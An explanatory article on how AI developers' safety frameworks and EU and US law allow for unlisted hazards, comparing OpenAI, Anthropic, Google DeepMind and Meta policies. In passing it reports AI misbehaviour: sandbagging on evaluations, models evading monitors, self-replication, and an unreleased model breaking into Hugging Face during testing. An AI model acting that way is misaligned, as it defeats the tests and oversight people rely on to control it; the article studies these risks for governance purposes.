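# Risk allowances for unlisted and emerging AI hazards

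## Why lists of named AI hazards leave some risk uncounted

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies, called safety frameworks, on how they will keep those models from causing very large harms. Each framework names a few hazards, usually biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and loss of human control over AI systems. For each hazard, it sets a level of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop work. A developer can stay below all of these levels and still expose the public to severe harm from a hazard that is not on the list. Allowances for unlisted hazards range from a catch-all clause in the framework to a share of the tolerable risk that the developer holds in reserve.

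Developers list hazards, meaning sources of harm. The risk that the public bears is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, a definition that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes from safety engineering standards.

### What a capability threshold does

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety frameworks in late 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research organisation METR, lists twelve companies that have published one.

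Most developers' lists of AI hazards rest on capability thresholds. To set one, a developer writes a threat model, which describes a plausible pathway from an AI model to a severe harm, and identifies what the AI model would have to be able to do to make that harm possible. The developer tests each new model for that capability, and a model that reaches the threshold must have stronger safeguards before work on it continues. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a person with basic technical training create a known threat. OpenAI may not release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, safeguards must also be in place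 during development.

These rules have had practical effects. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports, and had begun rewriting the framework.

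A limit can instead be stated as a probability of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from other industries. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Figures like these express a risk tolerance, the greatest probability of a given severity of harm that a developer or regulator will accept.

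Ability is only one factor in that probability. Two equally capable models can carry very different risks, depending on how many people want to misuse them, whether the safeguards hold and how well prepared society is. Koessler and colleagues propose that developers first choose a risk tolerance, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds, because ability is much easier to measure than risk. Developers seldom choose a risk tolerance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative limits on risk, unlike the rules in aviation or nuclear power.

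A capability threshold can miss hazards that nobody has listed, because it applies only to an ability that someone has thought to write down. The British nuclear limit, by contrast, applies to a death regardless of what went wrong in the plant to cause it. Switching to limits on the probability of harm would not by itself cover unlisted hazards, because analysts estimate a risk by adding up the pathways to harm they have identified. Koessler and colleagues accept that for AI those estimates may at first cover only a few key scenarios.

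### What developers list, and why the lists are short

Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey cover biological weapons, mostly together with chemical ones, and eleven cover cyberattack or malware. Six cover the automation of AI research, which could make development too fast for anyone to oversee. Four name loss of control or something close to it, such as a model that copies itself between servers. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list the manipulation of people. The lists also change. Microsoft had no separate entry for loss of control in that survey, but Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has one.

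Developers keep the lists short on purpose. OpenAI gives a hazard a threshold only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible without frontier AI, and either immediate or beyond remedy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, gives similar criteria and warns developers against being overly speculative. There is a fair case for short lists, since holding back a model is expensive and a threshold with no test will never trigger anything.

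But whether a hazard can be measured depends on the state of testing science, not on how dangerous it is, so a hazard that nobody yet knows how to test for fails OpenAI's criteria however bad it might be. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, goes further and calls it a doomed strategy to defend only against moves that one can lay out in detail. Astra is some evidence against such a sweeping verdict, since OpenAI foresaw that hazard, set a threshold for it and slowed down when a model came near. The criticism is much harder to answer for hazards that no one has laid out.

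### How a hazard comes to be unlisted

Developers have left some known hazards off their lists, such as concentration of power. A small group in a company or government could use AI systems to do the work of the soldiers, officials and employees whose cooperation rulers have always needed, and so take or keep control without anyone else's consent. Writers on AI risk have discussed this for years, yet none of the twelve frameworks in METR's table lists it. The tests for inclusion may exclude it because such a change could happen slowly and partly through lawful steps, and no evaluation of a single model would measure it.

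In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would handle persuasion outside its *Preparedness Framework*, through rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI returned to the subject a year later in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy Californian and EU law. That document lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risk categories, but OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. A framework can therefore name a hazard without having a working threshold for it.

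Other hazards are still under study, such as sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during evaluations. In 2025 OpenAI listed sandbagging among its "Research Categories", which cover capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet pass the five tests. It committed to developing threat models and measurements for these capabilities. If a model was found to be sandbagging, OpenAI's possible responses were to find a way of testing that overcame the problem, or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's abilities. The newer document goes part of the way towards a threshold. Its tiers for loss of control include models that underperform when told to, and more advanced ones that reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluations, though most of these tiers are also exploratory.

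Sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during testing, does little direct damage but makes the tests behind other thresholds unreliable. A model that conceals its skill in biology can score below the biology threshold even when its real ability exceeds it, so a hazard without its own threshold can make the listed risks look smaller than they are.

Lists also omit hazards that nobody has conceived of. No one can give a current example from AI, but refrigeration offers a past one. Early refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison people when they leaked, and some of which could burn. Around 1930, American chemists led by Thomas Midgley introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were neither flammable nor particularly toxic. Manufacturers later used them in aerosol cans and foams too. CFCs were an improvement on every hazard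 that a careful engineer of the time would have listed. As late as 1973, the British scientist James Lovelock, who had measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, wrote that their presence there was no conceivable hazard.

A year later the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified a hazard everyone had missed. The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields life on the ground from that light. Even they did not predict the worst damage, the deep loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring, which Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported in 1985. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in 1987, more than half a century after the compounds came into use.

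Midgley's team could not have set a threshold for ozone loss, because no one had yet worked out the chemistry. Checking against a list of known hazards even helped lead the team to these compounds, which passed because the harm they cause was not on the list. AI developers can at least search for unlisted hazards, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework a score of zero for its procedures for doing so.

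### Listed risk plus unlisted risk

Take the probability that a developer's models cause a severe harm within a year. If every possible event counts once, either under a listed hazard or under the unlisted ones, then

total risk = listed risk + unlisted risk.

Suppose that a developer keeps each of three domains (biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control) under 1 in 100,000 a year. The probability that at least one of them produces a severe harm cannot be greater than the sum of the three, so

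listed risk < 3 × 1/100,000 = 3 in 100,000.

This holds even if the domains are not independent, because an overlap between them, such as a model that escapes control and then launches a cyberattack, only lowers the figure.

The three limits don't cover unlisted risk, so they don't limit the total. If the listed risk is at its ceiling of 3 in 100,000 and the unlisted risk is 1 in a million, the total is 3.1 in 100,000, and the listed hazards account for nearly all of it. If the unlisted risk is instead 1 in 1,000, the total is 103 in 100,000, and the listed hazards account for about 3 per cent. The developer complies fully in both cases and cannot tell from its own thresholds which one it is in. In the second case, it could make all three limits ten times stricter, at great expense, and the total would fall only from 103 to 100.3 in 100,000.

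These numbers are invented, and they make current practice look better than it is, because developers rarely estimate a probability even for the hazards they list. The sum also means little without a definition of "severe". OpenAI's newer document covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, while its *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at thousands of deaths, so an event can fall under one policy but not the other.

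A single combined limit still leaves risk uncounted if it covers only the named hazards. American regulators used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers in a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. Koessler and colleagues report that the regulators later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The change simplified licensing and kept the overall level of permitted risk about the same. Neither the old limits nor the new one would have covered a fourth danger.

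Adding a hazard to the list moves its risk from the unlisted part of the total to the listed part. The total stays the same, and the public is no safer, until the developer does something about the hazard.

### Reserve, safety margin and residual risk

A developer that wants to limit total risk needs a risk budget, which is a tolerance for all hazards together, and has to keep part of it for hazards it has not listed. That part, the reserve, is easy to confuse with two other quantities that also appear to be left over.

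Residual risk is what remains of a risk after safeguards. Suppose a model would have a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of contributing to a biological attack without safeguards, and a 4 in a million risk with them. The 4 in a million is residual risk, and it belongs to a hazard that the developer has named, studied and tried to reduce. The EU AI Act, in a rule for high-risk AI systems that Koessler and colleagues quote, requires residual risk to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall. But an assessor who has only the named hazards to add up will get an overall figure that omits the risk from unlisted ones.

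A safety margin is the gap a developer keeps between its risk estimate and its limit in case the estimate is wrong. If the developer in the example trusted its estimate only to within a factor of two, it could refuse to release any model with an estimated biological risk above 5 in a million, half its limit of 1 in 100,000. OpenAI applies margins less numerically. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. It makes these allowances when it reviews the tiers for each of its named categories.

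A reserve for unlisted hazards would be necessary even if every one of those estimates were perfect, because knowing the biological risk exactly does not help with a hazard unrelated to biology. The margins for error in the estimates cannot reliably serve as that reserve. Three margins of 5 in a million add up to 15 in a million, but the developer set them aside because its estimates might be half the true values. If they are, the listed hazards use up the full 15 in a million and leave nothing for unlisted ones.

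Developers, lawmakers and researchers have responded to the risk from unlisted hazards with catch-all categories, open-ended legal duties, reserves within a total risk budget, and safeguards that work whatever the hazard turns out to be. They have also scanned for emerging hazards and estimated the unlisted risk from accident records, statistics and expert judgement.

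## How developers' frameworks admit new hazard categories

The easiest way to allow for unlisted hazards is to provide for them in the safety framework itself. A developer can add a catch-all category for severe hazards that the framework does not name, or set a procedure for adding new hazards to the list. OpenAI has tried both since 2023. Its list has also changed over time. For example, OpenAI listed persuasion, the use of AI to change what people believe or do, then removed it and later partly restored it.

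### OpenAI's search for unknown unknowns

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed four hazards: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, gather resources and copy itself with little human help. OpenAI wrote that the list was almost certainly incomplete. It promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", or categories of catastrophic risk it had not yet identified, and made this one of the framework's five main elements.

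OpenAI's Preparedness team was to look for new hazards by following research and monitoring how people misused released models. When it found a hazard worth adding, it would present a case, with proposed wording and the evidence for and against, in a monthly report to OpenAI's leadership, its board and its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The panel would assess the case, the leadership would decide, and the board could overrule the decision.

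OpenAI also had a theory of why four hazards might be enough for now. It had looked for a minimal set of "tripwires", abilities a model would need for any catastrophe the company could reasonably envision. An unlisted hazard can still set off an alarm if it depends on one of these abilities. For instance, a group using AI to seize power might well need a very persuasive or very autonomous model, and either would have crossed a threshold. This is an advantage of listing abilities instead of harms, but it lasts only as long as the set of tripwires stays complete, and it does not cover catastrophes that OpenAI failed to envision.

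The beta also came close to having a catch-all category. Its scorecard template had a row for unknown unknowns below the four listed hazards, rated "Low" both before and after safeguards. OpenAI marked all the entries as illustrative, so the rating was not an actual assessment. OpenAI defined four levels of risk for each listed hazard and sketched tests that could tell them apart, but it did neither for unknown unknowns. Its release rules applied to every category, so a "High" in that row would in principle have blocked a model, but OpenAI had not written down what would justify that rating.

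### The five tests of April 2025

When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it dropped both the row and the search. None of the change log's twelve entries mentions either. OpenAI can still add hazards when it reviews the framework, which it does at least once a year. The review draws on OpenAI's own research and on advice from outside experts, industry bodies and governments. The Safety Advisory Group considers proposed changes, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. But the revised framework does not specifically assign anyone to look for new hazards. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that once had this task, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

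OpenAI put more effort into the conditions for adding a category. A hazard becomes a "Tracked Category", with thresholds and mandatory safeguards, if it meets five criteria. It must be plausible, meaning OpenAI can identify a causal pathway to severe harm, and measurable, meaning the company can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm. The harm must meet the framework's standard for severity and be net new, meaning nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy by any feasible means.

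OpenAI placed capabilities that fall short of these tests in five Research Categories: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication came from the old autonomy category, and nuclear and radiological weapons from the old weapons category. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards were new as separate entries, but they concern the reliability of tests and safeguards, not a new domain of harm. OpenAI rearranged its list but added no new category of catastrophe in the sixteen months after it promised to look for unknown ones.

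OpenAI's framework offers little protection against hazards in its Research Categories. A model with long-range autonomy needs a report on safeguards against misalignment (pursuing aims its developer did not intend) only if it has also reached a High or Critical threshold for a tracked hazard. The requirement for models that can undermine safeguards has the same condition. A model that worked unsupervised for weeks but scored low on biology, cyberattack and self-improvement would trigger neither requirement. OpenAI's suggested response to autonomous replication is to move it to the tracked list. Protection against nuclear weapons risks is somewhat stronger, since OpenAI already trains its models to refuse questions about building these weapons and would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the American government.

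### Persuasion on and off the list

In the 2023 beta, OpenAI graded persuasion as fully as any other hazard. A model at the lowest level could write something about as persuasive as a poor article, and one at "Medium" could match an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. At "High", it would be as persuasive as someone who could change a country's direction. At "Critical", it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI also outlined tests, such as whether a model's articles shifted political views more than human-written ones did, and whether its emails could trick employees into giving up their passwords. OpenAI could not release a model that remained at "High" after safeguards. In a worked example, it releases a model that scored "High" for persuasion only after safeguards reduce the risk to "Medium".

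The 2025 revision removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI explained that the framework covers harms that meet a specific definition of severity, that persuasion did not fit the criteria, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It did not discuss each of the five tests. The severity test alone would explain much of the decision, since an election can be stolen without killing anyone or destroying property.

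thezvi accepted that society has to do part of the work but denied that this lets the company off, and pointed to the old Critical level as a reason for concern. He wanted persuasion kept at least as a Research Category. This is hard to answer, because OpenAI had created Research Categories in the same revision precisely for capabilities that fail the tests. Dropping persuasion also took away one of the original tripwires, and with it some protection against any unlisted hazard that works by persuading people.

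OpenAI brought persuasion back in May 2026, as "harmful manipulation", in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework defines severe harm partly by outcome (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses), whatever the cause. But it considers only "foreseeable and material" risks, which leaves out anything nobody has foreseen, and of those it addresses four named categories: cyberattack, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The EU's code of practice specifies the same four, so OpenAI seems to have restored manipulation because of a legal obligation and not because it passed the company's own tests.

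In 2023, OpenAI had a rule for when a model was too persuasive to release. Its 2026 document lists persuasion as a hazard again but has no such rule and sets no levels for it. For each of the other three categories, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm and defines three tiers. Only the document's plan for responding to safety incidents reaches well beyond these four categories. The plan covers many types of incident but starts only when someone detects one.

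OpenAI's list may soon change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said afterwards. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework built around safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about the risk of continuing a training run. Developers would have to argue that the whole run is safe, which might lead them to identify unlisted hazards, but they can only rebut dangers they have thought of.

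### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in late 2026

Anthropic revises its Responsible Scaling Policy often, which gives it many chances to add new hazards. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was the fourth version since April (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes recent changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and to the rules for redaction, governance and risk reports, but none of these changes adds a hazard.

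The May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework had something like a Research Category, a list of capabilities that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards. The list included cyber operations but left out persuasion, which Anthropic considered not yet well enough understood. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer had to propose any changes to the framework, and the board had to approve them.

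The August report addresses what may be unknown about a hazard Anthropic already lists. Anthropic argues that severe misalignment it has failed to detect is very unlikely to pervade its models. It bases this partly on experience with earlier models and partly on what it knows about its training processes. It also argues separately that its threat modelling is sufficient. This is more than most developers offer. Anthropic's argument here is about misalignment, but a similar one could in principle cover hazards outside its list.

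In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a capability threshold for harmful manipulation. The company also says that its assessments identify risks systematically. In April 2026, it next added "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reports that these sit below the main thresholds for weapons and misalignment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses a new model's weapons-related abilities against both the tracked levels and the main thresholds. The tracked levels should give earlier warning of hazards that Google already lists, but they do not add new hazards to the list.

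The April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* comes closest to a working catch-all. It lists cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Meta commits to including other risks that its threat modelling identifies if they meet four criteria much like OpenAI's: the risk must be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The modelling draws on published research, user feedback, serious incidents and near misses, and Meta holds workshops with experts to look for catastrophic outcomes it has missed. Meta's chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk must confirm any update to the framework, and updates are due at least every twelve months.

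Under Meta's framework, a hazard that the developer cannot assess can delay a model's development, whereas the other frameworks usually leave such a hazard off their lists. A model can reach Meta's Critical threshold by introducing new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta "cannot adequately characterize or bound with current methods". Meta may then continue development only once it has completed its risk assessments and its safeguards have reduced the risk to a moderate level.

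The clause belongs to a part of the definition that applies only when a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and the risk cannot be mitigated in the planned deployment. In the same revision, Meta relaxed the "uniquely enable" standard for most purposes, so that a model now only has to contribute substantially to a scenario, but it kept the old wording in this part of the definition. The revision also changed the consequence of reaching the Critical threshold from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

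Meta's approach to loss of control avoids some of the problem of listing hazards. Meta considers many of the possible harms not reasonably foreseeable, so it doesn't try to list them. It lists the failure of two controls that many of the pathways to harm would have to get past: the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and the ability to monitor it in operation. A model that can defeat its monitors is therefore a concern whatever harm it might go on to cause. This approach covers unforeseen harms only if they involve escaping control, so it would miss harm caused by a model doing what its users ask.

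Meta's framework has a section on emerging outcomes, which are hazards still under study. They include nuclear weapons and "physical autonomy", the control of machines such as drone swarms. As a first test for physical autonomy, the section proposes that if a model cannot steer a simulated drone from down the street to a particular piece of furniture in a house, Meta may conclude that the model could not do so in reality. But the surrounding text uses only "may" and "could", and no safeguard applies automatically while Meta studies these hazards. Manipulation is not among the emerging outcomes, although Meta's cyberattack category includes large-scale fraud and scams.

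### What SaferAI found in twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, assesses twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion if it does not mention the practice, and 10 per cent if it barely acknowledges it. Firm commitments score higher than statements of what a company may do.

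Every developer scored between 0 and 10 per cent on identifying new risk domains. Amazon and G42, an Emirati company, indicated that adversarial testing might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentioned that it might test for "emerging risks". No framework described a process explicitly meant to discover hazards that the developer had not already identified.

The researchers also calculated that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median of 18 per cent. Most developers could therefore improve a great deal by copying others, but there is almost nothing to copy on new hazards. The best example might be OpenAI's 2023 beta framework, which provided for a dedicated team and monthly reports and would probably have scored higher than any framework in force at the time of the study.

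These scores are for published text, and practice may be better or worse. Anthropic described open-ended adversarial testing in 2022, but SaferAI gave no credit for work that did not appear in the company's framework. By contrast, xAI released Grok 4 without the safety document that its framework had led people to expect. A developer could also score well with a badly designed process, because the scores do not measure quality. The text still matters more than usual for a catch-all or a search. Outsiders can see from a model's test results that a developer checks for biological risk, but they have no similar way to see whether it looks for hazards it has not named.

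Several of the frameworks have changed since SaferAI assessed them. Anthropic has replaced its May 2025 version, and Meta has replaced its first version. The finding still broadly holds for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, because the additions at Anthropic and Google DeepMind refine hazards already on their lists, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains no search for new ones. Meta is a partial exception because its workshops explicitly aim to discover new outcomes, and its clause on risks that it cannot bound attaches a consequence to finding one. But Meta does not specify how often it holds the workshops or how it decides that a search has been thorough enough.

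### Should a hazard have to be measurable?

A measurability test favours the hazards that people understand best, because a developer cannot build an evaluation without a fairly detailed idea of how the harm would come about. This can count against even well-known, severe hazards such as nuclear weapons. OpenAI listed them in 2023 but moved them to a Research Category in 2025, partly because the relevant knowledge is classified and the company cannot fully study the subject. It also cited physical obstacles such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, which is a better reason because it bears on how likely the harm is.

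Cohere, a Canadian developer, applies the same logic more openly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that the company declines to cover nuclear risks or self-replicating models because research on them is methodologically immature and often lacks clear threat models. Even if that description is accurate, immature research is weak evidence that a danger is small, and a company that waits for the field to mature could release several generations of models in the meantime.

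Defenders of the test can reply that a category without a measure has no effect on what a developer does. OpenAI's two attempts support this. The scorecard row for unknown unknowns had no levels, so it could not have stopped a model, and the same is true of harmful manipulation in 2026. Listing hazards on a hunch also takes time from people who could be working on the risks of biological weapons or cyberattack. If developers delay models over dangers that never materialise, they may find it harder to justify a delay when the evidence is good. The Frontier Model Forum warns against speculation for this sort of reason. Dropping the word "measurable" would not settle the matter. Meta has no separate measurability test, but it counts a harm as plausible only if it can define a scenario that it can simulate, which has much the same effect.

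A threshold needs a measure, as the reply says, but developers can make some decisions without one, and they already do so when a measurement has failed. If a model is hiding its abilities, OpenAI can assume a cautious upper bound on them. Meta treats a model as able to evade its monitors unless the company can rule this out with reasonable confidence. A Research Category could likewise carry a default restriction, such as release to a small group of users, until the developer has a usable test. Neither OpenAI nor Meta sets such a default for its categories under study, or a deadline for developing a test or explaining why it doesn't have one.

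Persuasion complicates the argument for both sides, because measurement does not seem to have been the main obstacle to including it. OpenAI sketched tests for persuasion in 2023, then removed the category from its framework in 2025, citing severity. Google DeepMind, which could draw on much the same science, then set a threshold for it. A hazard that works slowly, or that damages institutions without killing people, can fail OpenAI's criteria for inclusion even if it can be measured well. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms unfold gradually or can be partly remedied, and leaves them to safety processes outside its framework.

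Rules of this kind can help with a hazard that someone already suspects, but they are much less useful for one that nobody has thought of. Meta cannot bound the risk from an unimagined hazard for any of its models, so if it applied its clause on unbounded risks literally, it could never release anything. In practice, its officers have to decide which suspicions are serious enough to count, and the clause has no effect until someone reports a suspicion to them.

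## Open-ended duties in the EU Code of Practice and US state law

Developers that write their own frameworks can leave out any search for new hazards, and most have. In the EU, searching for new hazards is part of complying with the law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" those models pose, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to do so. California and New York instead defined catastrophic risk in statute and attached duties to that definition.

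Independent experts drafted the Code for the European Commission. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments on safety and security, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements. The Commission enforces the Act through its AI Office.

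### Two tracks for identifying risks

Measure 2.1 of the Code has two tracks. On the first, the developer compiles its own list of risks that could stem from its model and could be systemic. These risks are of five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The developer has to draw on the Code's examples, which include major accidents, harm to the environment, threats to economic security, harm to public mental health and concentration of power. Signatories therefore have to consider concentration of power, which developers had left off their own lists.

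When compiling this list, the developer must consider outside information such as research, forecasts and interviews, and what it knows about its own and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. It must also consider anything relevant that the AI Office or the Office's scientific advisers have told it.

Next, the developer analyses the entries to decide which are systemic. A systemic risk has three essential characteristics: it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and it can spread at scale through the products and services built on a model. Other features, such as speed and irreversibility, support the finding but are not essential. The developer also considers where each risk might come from, using lists of model capabilities, tendencies and circumstances of use. The lists include long-term planning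 and collusion with other AI systems, and the Code describes them as non-exhaustive.

The second track requires the developer to treat four specified risks as systemic, whatever its own analysis suggests: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.

The first track is the kind of organised search that SaferAI's researchers could not find in any developer's framework. It still depends on someone who can name the risk. Chemists in 1930, if asked to consider risks to "the environment", would probably not have predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer.

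### Public mental health as an example

Suppose a developer suspects its chatbot of worsening delusions in some users. Public mental health is one of the Code's examples, so the developer has to consider it when compiling its list of risks. It might then drop the risk on the grounds that much weaker chatbots also flatter vulnerable people, so the risk is not specific to advanced models. But a more advanced model may be more persuasive and remember more about each user, and the Code treats a risk that grows with capability or reach as more likely to be systemic. The developer decides for itself whether to drop the risk, which it could not do with cyberattack. It has to describe its identification process to the AI Office and keep track of key decisions in case the Office asks, but the Code does not expressly require a reason for every risk it drops.

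If the developer keeps the risk, Measure 2.2 requires it to write an appropriate number of scenarios in appropriate detail. One might describe a user in the early stages of psychosis who talks to the model for hours every night, with the model agreeing that the neighbours are spying on him. Another might describe lonely teenagers who come to rely on the model and withdraw from their friends.

The developer then gathers evidence, tests the model, works out how the harm would occur and estimates its probability and severity. The Code suggests gathering evidence through methods such as surveys and community consultations that include vulnerable groups. The estimate can be a number or a description. Suppose the model has 40 million users in the EU and each year causes a crisis requiring hospital treatment in 1 of every 200,000 (both figures are invented). The risk to each user is tiny, but the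 annual total is 200 hospital admissions. Another developer could summarise the same evidence as "unlikely" with a "high" impact, a format the Code gives as an example.

So far, the Code's requirements are much the same as for a specified risk. They differ in Measure 4.1, which covers how the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. For cyberattack, the developer has to define measurable tiers of risk based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. For mental health, the developer can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For example, it could accept the risk if the model endorses a delusion in fewer than 1 in 10,000 test conversations, or if a panel of psychiatrists is satisfied. It has to justify its choice, but these criteria need not be measurable. A developer that sets no tiers for a risk also does not have to forecast when its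 models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.

This freedom makes sense because harm to mental health depends heavily on who uses a model and how, so a capability tier would fit it badly. The freedom also removes the need to measure a hazard, which keeps some hazards off developers' own lists. OpenAI does not set thresholds for a hazard it cannot measure, but a signatory to the Code can keep such a hazard on its list and judge it by other means. Under Measure 4.2, a developer may proceed with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, so an unacceptable risk to mental health should stop a release just as an unacceptable risk of cyberattack would.

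Developers can weaken these open-ended duties by setting themselves easy criteria. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate risks, document them and report them to the AI Office, even for biological weapons, which are a specified risk. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues more broadly that developers still partly define what compliance and safety mean, and that nobody makes them disclose choices such as when to stop testing. Both criticisms are stronger when the developer has also chosen the type of criterion for a risk.

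Specifying a risk does not guarantee a clear threshold either. OpenAI has outlined how its safety work aligns with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*), but it has published no tiers for harmful manipulation in the framework it wrote to meet these laws. This is hard to reconcile with Measure 4.1, although the Code allows developers to publish only a summary of what they give the AI Office.

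### The safety margin

The Code requires a developer to include a safety margin when it applies its criteria. The margin must be appropriate for the risk and allow for uncertainty about the sources of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. For instance, a model may become more capable after the assessment, testers may miss some of its capabilities, and users may find a way around its safeguards. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

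In the mental health example, the developer might tighten its limit to 1 in 20,000 test conversations because its testers cannot imitate every kind of vulnerable user. The Code applies the criteria, including the margin, to "each identified systemic risk", so it requires an ordinary safety margin, not a reserve for unidentified risks.

The Code's glossary could support a wider margin. It defines "systemic risk assessment" to include identifying risks, so the "limitations" that the margin must reflect could include a failure to identify a risk. On this reading, a developer whose earlier lists had missed hazards would have to widen its margins. The argument is fairly convincing for a missed pathway to a known harm, such as a cyberattack by a method that nobody tested. It is much less convincing for a new kind of harm, because there would be no identified risk to apply the margin to.

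### What "overall systemic risk" includes

Measure 4.1 also requires the developer to determine whether "the overall systemic risk" is acceptable, a phrase that the Code does not define. Read narrowly, it means all the identified risks taken together. Even on this reading, a model can fail when each risk is acceptable separately. For example, a developer might accept five risks of 1 in 100,000 each but tolerate only 3 in 100,000 from the model as a whole. Unless the risks overlap a great deal, they total close to 5 in 100,000, so the model fails.

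On a broader reading, overall risk includes hazards that the developer has not identified. The wording partly supports this, since the drafters put "identified" before the individual risks but not before the overall risk. Article 55 of the AI Act refers to "possible" systemic risks, which also seems broader than the risks a developer has listed. The Code's introductory recitals call for interpreting it in line with its purpose so that it remains "future-proof", and they cite the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess.

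These are recognised kinds of legal argument. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which concerns a different commitment, interprets the Code by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose. It also considers the EU law principles that measures should be proportionate and that rules should have practical effect.

By these methods, the narrow reading is stronger. The developer decides whether overall risk is acceptable by applying its criteria to the identified risks. The recital on precaution deals with risks for which the data are poor, so somebody must already have noticed them. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to negative effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable", and a hazard that nobody has thought of is hardly foreseeable. Proportionality also supports the narrow reading, because no developer can show that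 a risk it has never conceived of is acceptable, so no model could pass if the broad reading applied literally. Meta's clause on risks it cannot bound has the same problem.

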